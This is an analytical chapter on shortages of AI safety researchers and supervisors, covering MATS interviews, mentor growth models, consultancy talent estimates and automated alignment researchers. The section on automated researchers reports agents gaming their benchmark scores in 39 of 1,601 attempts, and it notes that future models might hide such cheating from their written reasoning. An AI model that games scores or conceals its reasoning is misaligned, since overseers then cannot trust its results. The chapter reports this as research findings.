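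He blamed recruitment through effective altruism's university clubs, which brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, though not necessarily the degree, which he doesn't have himself. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He also wanted the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, as he thought some people were starting to do around ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

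Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, but they expect different things from outsiders. Yudkowsky thought that established talents from other fields would probably not know what needed doing, while Wentworth had met physicists at a conference on alignment theory who did know. Those physicists may not be typical of the ones a recruiter could find, because they had already chosen the subject and many were already making progress.

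His critics defended the work as well as the people. A later reviewer of his post wrote that choosing problems because they are tractable is often good judgement, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS's fellows. The reviewer also repeated Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. An organiser of ILIAD itself thought the blanket dismissal silly. The organiser considered research on supervising AI systems vitally important, and thought that even alarming demonstrations probably influenced policy more than deep theory did.

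Suppose a hard problem offers a 1 in 500 chance of a result worth 1,000 units, and an easier one offers an even chance of a result worth 10. The expected values are

1,000 / 500 = 2 and 10 / 2 = 5,

so the easier problem is the better choice. If there is an 80 per cent chance that its result will stop working on much more capable systems, and be worth nothing then, its expected value falls to 1 and the hard problem wins. The dispute is mostly about that 80 per cent. The reviewer and Wentworth could agree about how hard every problem is and still disagree about which to work on.

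Aschenbrenner had made almost the opposite complaint the year before. He too thought barely anyone was working on the core difficulties, but he objected to abstract theory with little connection to real machine-learning systems. Wentworth and Aschenbrenner each concluded that most of the field was working on the wrong things, but they would have sent new recruits in different directions. Their disagreement lends some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the field cannot reliably recognise progress. It also makes it risky to rebuild recruitment around any one person's idea of the hard problem. A second reviewer of Wentworth's post, who found much of it insightful, questioned whether alignment should aim at a single problem, arguing that people with well-developed research taste can do great work by following their curiosity.

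### Where trained people end up

People who learn to do alignment research also learn a good deal about machine learning, and may use that knowledge to make AI more powerful. This worry led some people to ask whether helping the field grow was a good idea. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. By its own estimate, 500 to 600 people used the office, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. In January 2023 Lightcone decided to close it, according to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, was concerned that the community the office served was strengthening the companies building advanced AI.

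Career figures suggest that few trainees move directly into capabilities research. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, only 1.4 per cent of respondents worked on it, though more than half of the alumni did not answer. Suppose 1,000 people finish such programmes, 800 go into safety and 14 go into capabilities. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the 14 would increase the number of capabilities researchers by about 0.014 per cent, while the 800 would more than triple the number of alignment researchers. For the programmes to do harm in this way, the few who go into capabilities would have to be extraordinarily influential. That can happen, since someone who founds an AI company or makes a major technical discovery has much more influence than a typical researcher among 100,000.

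The larger part of the worry is that safety researchers may help AI companies move faster, which their job titles don't show. A safety researcher at an AI company may make its models follow instructions better, which also makes them better products. Having the researcher on staff may also help the company recruit, or reassure governments and customers. In McAleese's 2025 list, 90 of the 620 technical workers, about 15 per cent, are at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and more than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined its staff. Any survey of whether alumni work on AI safety would count these people as successes, but no alumni survey can measure whether the companies would have moved more slowly without them.

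Wentworth adds a reason to expect companies to choose convenient advice. He imagines the head of an AI company, who wants to win the race but needs a safety strategy, consulting two serious thinkers. One believes that alignment is incompatible with racing, and the other has a theory that, read generously, sometimes permits it. The company adopts a simplified version of the second theory. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and if it does, training more safety researchers would mostly give companies more theories to choose from.

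The case for joining a company is that somebody there has to apply the safety methods, and Yudkowsky himself had said in 2013 that outsiders could not simply hand them over. If so, keeping safety researchers out of these companies would protect their independence but waste much of their work.

Soares was unconvinced by the common defence that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. He thought such research usually does more harm than good, because it uses up serial time. In the example with 48 researchers, doubling the field to 96 saves two years. If the larger field's discoveries also bring dangerous AI forward by one year, the field gains a year overall. If they bring it forward by three, it loses one. The next doubling saves only a year, so with each expansion a smaller side effect is enough to cancel the gain. The calculation doesn't estimate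 how large these side effects are, and Habryka and Soares had to judge their size without measurements.

### Aligning AI or slowing it

MIRI had done more than any other organisation to argue that the world needed more alignment researchers. In 2024 it acted on the doubt about that claim and decided to put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In McAleese's lists, the entry for MIRI as an agent-foundations group of ten people ends in 2024, and a new entry for MIRI as an advocacy organisation of five people begins that year.

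This was close to what Hibbard had recommended in 2003, when he called for a public movement strong enough to bring about regulation. It also fits a criticism that Christiano made in 2022. Yudkowsky had discussed the idea that the first successful AI project could use its AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems, for example by restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano thought ordinary political influence was a more promising way to get such restrictions. He agreed that success would be unusual by historical standards, and he called "don't build powerful AI" a difficult policy problem, requiring international cooperation of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. But he thought success was much more likely than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chances implied.

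The 2026 debate over whether to concentrate on aligning AI or on slowing it is partly about what researchers could do with extra time. In the earlier example, no number of researchers can finish a task that includes 8 years of serial work if dangerous AI is 7 years away. With a three-year delay, 96 researchers are enough. Without any alignment researchers, the same delay only moves the danger from year 7 to year 10. So people who believe most of the remaining work is serial have the strongest reason to want a slowdown, and a slowdown gives them a stronger reason to keep training researchers.

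The two aims compete for people and money in the short run. A slowdown needs officials who can draft a rule, diplomats who can negotiate it, and engineers who can detect a hidden data centre, and a typical alignment fellowship doesn't train people for any of these jobs. Some people who could do this work are already technical researchers, like the graduate in Wentworth's story who gave up on a hard problem and went into policy. In McAleese's 2025 list, organisations that mainly did advocacy had 79 full-time workers in total, about an eighth as many as worked on the technical side.

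## 2024 to 2026: the shortage of senior researchers who can supervise

While Yudkowsky, Wentworth and others doubted that more researchers would make AI safer, organisations with money to hire complained that they could not find suitable candidates. Fellowships were training hundreds of newcomers, but many struggled to find jobs while posts stayed open. MATS asked employers about their hiring needs in early 2024 and again in late 2025. By the second study, employers were complaining more specifically that the field lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones.

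### Two rounds of interviews

For the first study, MATS held 31 interviews. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had looked for every AI safety organisation that was hiring and spoken to the most senior person it could reach. It had set out to check the common claim in the field that a lack of research leaders was the main thing holding AI safety back, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even they often needed a good manager more than someone with new ideas.

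In the last quarter of 2025 MATS Research, the same organisation, held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and other organisations. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote up the results. This time the main finding was the lack of supervisors.

The difference may reflect a real change, since the number of juniors had grown a lot in the meantime, but MATS also interviewed fewer people and covered more kinds of work. MATS describes the second study as a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many interviewees held a given view. It chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, and only a few interviews were about governance. MATS also has an interest in the answer, because it raises money to train the people these employers might hire.

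Interviews like these are more likely to reveal a shortage of people than a shortage of money, because an organisation that has valuable work but can't afford to open a post has no hiring manager to interview.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The first study introduced the terms Connector, Iterator and Amplifier. Connectors start new lines of research by linking theoretical arguments about AI to experiments. Kidd's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, work within an existing line of research. Amplifiers make other researchers more productive by managing people and projects. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd compared them to technical programme managers at software companies, who understand the engineering but do little of it themselves.

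| | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Few organisations wanted another | Still low, but most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
| Iterators | Highest at most organisations | Still highest, with more emphasis on research taste |
| Amplifiers | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance and policy |

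A typical request in 2024 was for 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Connectors came last partly because MATS asked founders. Most small organisations form around one Connector's idea, and the founder then needs people to test it rather than another Connector. MATS acknowledges that training people who can set research agendas may be worth more to the field than training people to work on existing ones, whatever employers currently want.

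The host of Into AI Safety passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd replied that a good Iterator forms original hypotheses and has strong research taste. He compared this to physics, where most researchers do good work without founding a new branch of the field. The people running research groups told him they already had more ideas than they could test. He also asked how those who reject all the current ideas would recognise a better one.

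Kidd's reply relies on the judgement of people who already have an agenda, but Wentworth complained that most of those agendas avoid the hard part of the problem. If Wentworth is right, a long queue of untested ideas is no reason to train more people to test them. The host also said that one or two MATS alumni he had worked with were technically strong but less good at framing a hypothesis and testing it rigorously, so some fellows may finish without the taste that Kidd considers part of being an Iterator.

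Nobody has a reliable way to train Connectors. When Kidd asked Shlegeris how to produce more people like him, Shlegeris suggested textbooks on game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, a list that resembles the one Yudkowsky drew up in 2006. But Shlegeris's stream at MATS mostly trains Iterators.

The expected rise in demand for Connectors depends on a forecast that AI systems will take over much of the routine experimental work. Kidd started from the same premise but told The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, someone affiliated with MATS replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the three types still seemed useful. A student who spends three years preparing for one of these roles is therefore relying on an untested forecast.

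### Why employers avoid people who need supervision

According to MATS Research, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before mentoring quality falls, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own questions and contribute immediately. Juniors learn to do this mainly by working under someone experienced, so an employer who refuses to supervise them also helps keep the next generation of supervisors small.

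An invented example shows why an employer might leave a post empty when a good junior is available. A senior researcher can spare 15 hours a week to support other people. A junior needs 5 hours and an independent researcher needs 1. Hiring one junior therefore uses time that could have supported 5 independent researchers, so it may make sense to wait for them, even if the junior's work would be worth more than the salary. But if no independent researchers apply, the 15 hours go unused and waiting was a mistake.

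The employer also pays the whole cost of training but may not keep the benefit. A small non-profit can spend two years turning a graduate into an independent researcher, only for an AI company to hire that person at several times the salary. The field still gains a supervisor, but the non-profit has to start again. Each employer would prefer that someone else do the training, which is a reason for donors to fund fellowships.

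Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week would take up nearly half of a 40-hour week. The Anthropic team was tripling in size every year, so Kidd said the question was whether a new hire was good enough to justify the extra management and could soon take on some of it.

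Some vacancies have causes other than a lack of supervision. MATS Research found that some large organisations had people free to supervise but could not hire because of internal rules on headcount. AI companies also need people to build safety methods into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these jobs from their own staff, because the work requires years of software engineering and knowledge of the company's systems. Fellowships cannot easily prepare people for this work because it can be learned only inside the company.

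### Mentors whom MATS turned away

Kidd said on Into AI Safety that mentorship was the main bottleneck in the field. But he also said that 275 people had applied to mentor at MATS for one summer, and that it had to reject about 80 per cent of them. He estimated that at least 100 of those rejected were good enough. About 30 advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth and rejected the bottom 40 per cent. It chose among the rest partly by how fellows had rated returning mentors and partly by which subjects it wanted to cover.

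If each of those 100 could supervise three fellows, they would provide 300 more places. So a shortage of willing mentors did not limit MATS at the fellowship stage. Kidd passed the mentors' names to other programmes, so some of them probably found fellows elsewhere.

The two claims are compatible if they refer to different jobs. A MATS mentor advises a few people for about three months, with help from MATS staff. An employer needs someone to be responsible for a new researcher's work for years. Many people who would gladly mentor at MATS cannot or will not take on that longer responsibility. Adding fellowship mentors may therefore produce more graduates without adding anyone to supervise them in their first job.

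### Why a reference counts for more than a degree

When a hiring mistake uses up scarce supervision, employers want strong evidence that a candidate can work independently. MATS Research found that employers most trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, followed by a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they knew. Both counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A paper with several authors does not show who chose the question or who noticed that the first experiment was wrong.

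Academic references are less useful because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Suppose one applicant in five can work independently. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If professors write a glowing letter for 95 per cent of those who can and 85 per cent of those who can't, the letter raises the probability that an applicant is independent from 20 to only 22 per cent. If a known researcher recommends 80 per cent of those who can and 10 per cent of those who can't, a recommendation raises it to

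(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67 per cent.

The second letter is useful because its writer refuses to recommend most people. If mentors start recommending everyone, perhaps to help their fellows or their programme, their letters will be no more useful than the professor's.

Relying on references also shuts out people whom no known researcher has met. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that people in shared offices in Berkeley and London hear things nobody publishes. He said Americans who want technical jobs in AI safety should move to the Bay Area, but acknowledged that not everyone can afford to. An able researcher in a country without such an office may have better publications than a MATS fellow and still find it harder to get a job.

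### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Suppose each mentor trains 3 people a year, and 10 per cent of them become mentors 4 years later. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for the field. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, it grows at the rate

dM/dt = 3 × 0.10 × M(t − 4).

The mentors who start in 2030 are people who trained in 2026, and the number of places in 2026 depended on how many mentors there were then. If M grows at a steady rate r, there were fewer mentors four years ago by a factor of e⁻⁴ʳ, so

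r = 0.3 e⁻⁴ʳ.

The solution is about 0.16, so the number of mentors grows by about 16 per cent a year and doubles in about 4.4 years. Without the delay it would grow by 30 per cent a year and double in 2.3 years.

| Change to the assumptions | Years to double |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Trainees become mentors after 2 years | 3.5 |
| Each mentor trains 6 people a year | 3.0 |
| Both of these changes | 2.2 |
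| Only 5 per cent of trainees become mentors | 6.9 |
| One mentor in ten leaves each year | 6.9 |

Doubling the number of trainees per mentor helps more than halving the delay, but only if it does not make the training worse. If each mentor has six trainees and only 5 per cent of them become mentors, the number of mentors doubles in 4.4 years, as before.

Kidd said the research non-profit FAR.AI was doubling its staff every year, which is much faster than this. If an organisation growing at that rate starts with 5 people per supervisor, and its supervisors multiply only at the rate in the model, it will have nearly 15 people per supervisor after two years. It would have to bring in experienced people, accept less supervision or grow more slowly.

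The formula applies to a field that has been training people at this rate for years. If training starts only now, no new mentors appear for the first four years, and the first doubling takes about 7.3 years. Yudkowsky's argument for starting early therefore applies to supervisors at least as much as to researchers.

The model leaves out people who arrive from other fields already able to supervise. In a field of 100 mentors, 16 such arrivals a year would at first add as many mentors as the field's own training does. The model also assumes that every trainee finds a job in which to gain experience, but employers' reluctance to supervise prevents this. It ignores mentors' own research, although supervising six trainees takes time that could go to research. Finally, it assumes that all mentors are equally good and that AI systems neither help with supervision nor do any of the research.

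Kidd said that MATS picks the people it can bring most quickly into leading research, even if the programme would make a larger difference to someone else. That should raise the share who become mentors, but some of them would have become mentors without MATS, and it is unclear whether the 10 per cent should include them.

### The proposed remedies

Employers told MATS Research that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision, so they wanted to observe candidates for longer. Some also wanted four-week trials, which would test four or five times as many people but produce less research. MATS Research admits that the two requests seem to conflict. A short trial could identify promising people for a longer project, but candidates with families or existing jobs may be unable to do both.

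A cheaper proposal is for mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. If mentors were honest, an employer could compare candidates from different programmes without knowing every mentor personally. Fellows could also practise on shared computing clusters and large codebases, as they would at a company. MATS Research also suggests giving them a broader view of the field, including forecasting, the economics of computing power, and the assumptions behind different research agendas.

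Longer observation, trials and evaluations would help employers choose people who are already independent. They would create more supervisors only if they made employers willing to risk hiring more juniors, or if programmes used the results to improve their teaching. Giving new researchers responsibility earlier would address the delay in the model more directly. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that many MATS fellows already supervise teams at AI Safety Camp or SPAR during the fellowship or soon afterwards. It is unknown whether they supervise well enough to train independent researchers, and they may pass on mistakes that a more experienced mentor would catch.

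Splitting the supervisor's job could increase the number of trainees without reducing the attention each one gets. Kidd described employers who want a good manager with research experience as trying to hit two targets at once. Google separates managing people from leading research, and MATS does something similar with its research managers. In the earlier example, if a manager took over 3 of the 5 hours each junior needs, the senior researcher could support seven juniors instead of three, but the organisation would have to find that manager.

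### Managers, operations, security and policy

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek's review of published material on hiring, lists research managers among the hardest people to find. They do not need to be outstanding researchers, so some people who plan a research career might achieve more by managing others. But the fellowships mostly select and train people for research, and research jobs usually pay better than jobs in operations.

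Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as contracts, salaries and recruitment. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but someone who runs a research programme needs to know the field well. Zurek found that heads of operations were especially scarce. Employers mostly have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little interest in AI safety. Without a good head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on more researchers even when it has the money and the supervisors.

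Many of these posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. MATS hired only 2 to 3 per cent of its applicants for operations roles, but Kidd was very happy with the team and doubted that MATS was short of qualified applicants. MATS may find it easier to recruit because it is well known. He and his host on Into AI Safety agreed that operations work has low status in the field. Both had heard of people looking disappointed when someone told them they worked in operations.

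A shortage of leaders would be harder to see, because when an organisation can't find a director, one of its researchers may take the job out of duty. That fills the vacancy, but the organisation then does less research. Zurek had heard of several organisations that struggled to find a leader, but she found no systematic data on this and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

Zurek cites an analysis that found that nearly half of the AI companies' posts on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information-security skills. Few programmes train people for AI security work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts which areas of AI research were important and where $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Several areas of security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting the supply chain, scored high on importance but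 low on expected progress. A shortage of specialists could explain the low scores, but so could the work's need for expensive infrastructure and more than two years. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each area received about five ratings on average.

Policy organisations need people who understand both the technology and government. Interviewees in the second MATS study said that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what powers they have or how a law gets made. MATS Research recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, because much of this knowledge comes only from experience. Zurek found 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guessed that they produce several hundred graduates a year. Few of those graduates may be able to take a given post, because the jobs can also require a particular citizenship, a security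 clearance or a law degree, and most are in Washington or Brussels.

Zurek had been around the field for only four months when she published the review, and she warned that most of it relied on a few sources, especially Kidd and MATS, so its agreement with the MATS interviews is not independent confirmation. Readers also challenged her claim that there are hardly any groups outside AI safety and effective altruism from which to recruit people who can build a field. Zurek replied to one that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to look for them. Another was not persuaded and pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded some 130 years ago, and to the labour and social-justice movements, which have decades of experience organising people. If that reader is right, AI safety may need recruiters more than another training programme.

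### Looking for researchers among three million consultants

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers were available at IT consultancies, which hire out engineers by the project and which AI safety rarely recruits from. In the summer of 2025 they collected names of firms from personal contacts, web searches, a business database, research papers and conference records. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine-learning services. These firms had about 3.27 million employees in total.

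The team wanted people who could build and train a language model from scratch, turn a research paper into working code, and find out why training had gone wrong. They searched LinkedIn profiles by keyword and, where they could get the full profiles, also used three language models. Their central estimate was 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. The central estimate is nearly twice the roughly 600 technical AI safety workers McAleese counted in 2025, but the lower end of the interval is less than half of McAleese's count.

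People this rare are hard to identify from their profiles. In a test on 585 profiles that two reviewers had rated, the team's combined method identified 79 per cent of the suitable people and wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of the others. At that error rate, it would wrongly accept about 240,000 of the 3.27 million. The team therefore combined the evidence from each profile with a prior assumption about how common such people are, ranging from 10 per cent of staff at firms with fewer than 100 employees to 0.1 per cent at firms with 10,000 or more. The total depends heavily on these assumptions. It could also be too low, since the same approach found only 9 researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which the team called implausible.

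About half of the estimated researchers worked at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, although those firms had only a tiny share of the total staff. The team detected nobody suitable in almost a third of the 403 firms. A funder who hired a giant consultancy might therefore get no suitable researchers unless it specified which group it wanted to work with.

The team also approached 97 firms about a two-month project, 57 of which were not among the consultancies they had identified. Twenty applied and eight did a three-day trial, with two people working full-time. They had to add a published method for making a model forget data to an existing body of code, and two machine-learning researchers scored the results. Three firms scored above 90 per cent and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Their prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, though two did the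 trial free of charge. (Anthropic's stipend for its American fellows comes to about $96 an hour for a 40-hour week.)

Five of the eight firms succeeded, which is compatible with a true pass rate of about 25 to 90 per cent, and all eight had applied and been selected. The trial shows that some people outside AI safety can carry out a demanding technical task within days. It did not test whether they could choose a worthwhile question, because Schons and colleagues supplied the task.

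Even the highly competent firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and take responsibility for the direction of the research. The consultants could add many Iterators, but each project would take some time from senior researchers, who are already scarce. A firm with its own managers might need less of that time than the same number of fellows would. If a senior researcher could direct ten consultants in the five hours a week that one junior takes, hiring the firm would ease the shortage, but a three-day trial could not measure how much senior time a firm would need.

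## 2025 and 2026: automated researchers and the time left to train people

The consultants in the trial by Schons and colleagues charged up to $350 an hour to carry out a research task that somebody else had set. By August 2026 an AI agent could do some such tasks for a few dollars an hour. If agents take over much of the work that fellowships teach, the shortage of researchers may end without anyone training more of them, or it may shift to work that agents do badly.

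In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. They built AI agents to work on one direction, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then set agents to work on ten faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request). Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow. The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title's "well-characterized" is an important limit, because the team chose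 failures that public benchmarks could already measure.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the other agents' results, propose a training method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored it. The rules forbade training on benchmark questions or making the model imitate a stronger one.

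The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such shares. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5. If it closes half on two of them and makes no progress on the third, it scores

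∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 0) = 0,

so a method cannot win by fixing one symptom. The team also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

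For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing a method. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The scoring made that a heavy handicap, since an agent could see which benchmark had reduced its score to zero and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points,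 the top score would still be about 8 points above the method's true value.

One comparison in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and six human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the agents' figure is an average of their final results from several runs, while the researchers' figure is an average of their ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the gap.

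Advice from the researchers did not help the agents. The team started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups reached similar scores. But the agents may still have depended on the work of earlier researchers. All of them had read the survey of existing research, and when the team removed it in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run. Of the agents' methods for sycophancy, 98 per cent used one published technique.

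They were also cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against the $150 an hour that Chen's team paid the researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost

5 × 48 × $4 = $960,

which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the $960 leaves out the computing for training the models.

In a smaller trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both figures come from Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agent had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65 per cent may be too high.

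### Two questions without a benchmark

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to judge what the agents wrote. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and computing for experiments.

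The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors. But the original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

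Both agents abandoned promising ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Each finished with more than half of its language-model budget unspent. These are failures of research taste, which MATS's interviewees also found hard to develop in people.

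Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the study does not show that a person would have done better in that time. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the cause was probably not specific to Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

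### Choosing questions and checking answers

The two studies differ mainly in who defined success. Chen's team gave the agents benchmarks that people had chosen and validated, while the agents in the other study had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 weeks: 2 to choose the question, 14 to run experiments and 4 to check the results. (These numbers are invented.) If agents cut the experiments to 1 week, the project takes 7 weeks, and the researcher can finish nearly three times as many projects. Each project would still need 6 weeks even if the experiments took no time. The agents therefore make people who can choose questions and check results more valuable, and leave little work for people who can only run experiments.

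Checking may be the harder part of research to automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that looks convincing but contains a critical error that neither people nor agents notice. They expect such errors because alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. People who used the research would then build a misaligned system, confident that it was safe. The paper sets aside the risks that an AI sabotages the research or that the research fails and everyone knows it.

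More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If ten reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of missing an error, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent.

If the ten are copies of one AI model with the same blind spot, the chance stays near 50 per cent. Ten people who learned from the same mentor could have a similar problem.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft. They rightly rejected two bad papers, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted a good one. Even research with a numerical score needs someone to watch for cheating. Chen's team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to reveal it in their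 written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

Agents may also help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that they could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI research. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested building automated researchers to work on alignment while people stay involved. Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. How many people his plan needs depends on how many agents one person can supervise, which neither of the two studies measured.

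### Why AI tools favour senior people

Employers told MATS Research that they already see a similar pattern in engineering, where senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed and tell the tool how to correct it. Juniors often accept such code uncritically, and someone has to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

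An employer who follows this reasoning will hire one senior person with AI tools and no juniors, but a field that stops training juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, a tenth of whom leave each year, and needs four years to train a replacement. If it stops taking juniors today, those already in training can replace the leavers for four years, and the number stays at 100. Five years after that,

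100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59

remain. The field would notice nothing for the first four years, and if it then resumed training, it would wait another four for the first new supervisor. If AI can supervise research by then, this does not matter.

There is little evidence yet that employers have stopped hiring juniors. LinkedIn found that entry-level hiring in the United States was 6 per cent lower between December 2025 and February 2026 than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. That figure covers all kinds of work, and "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job title among young workers.

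### Nine useful months

In late 2026 Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked everyone who thought they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She had previously told such people "maybe", but now she thought that superintelligence, AI smarter than people in every way, might be only a year or two away, and that 2027 could be the last year in which most people could make a difference. Her request included people whose current work was saving children's lives.

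Rodriguez passed on a calculation by Claire Zabel, whose team at Coefficient Giving looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. Let *H* be the number of months in which people can still contribute, and *s* the number they need to switch. The useful time is

U = H − s.

If 12 months are left and switching takes 3, 9 are useful, and waiting one month loses 1/9 of them, or about 11 per cent. The results are very different for other horizons and longer training. Each cell in this table gives the useful months and, in brackets, the share lost by waiting one month.

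| Time left | 3-month switch | One year of fellowships | Four-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 (11%) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 57 (1.8%) | 48 (2.1%) | 12 (8.3%) |
| 10 years | 117 (0.9%) | 108 (0.9%) | 72 (1.4%) |

The ten years of preparation that Yudkowsky had in mind would leave no useful time in any row. A doctorate is the better choice only if it makes each later month of work valuable enough to make up for the lost time. Each month would have to be about 4.8 times as valuable (57/12) with five years left, and about 1.6 times as valuable (117/72) with ten.

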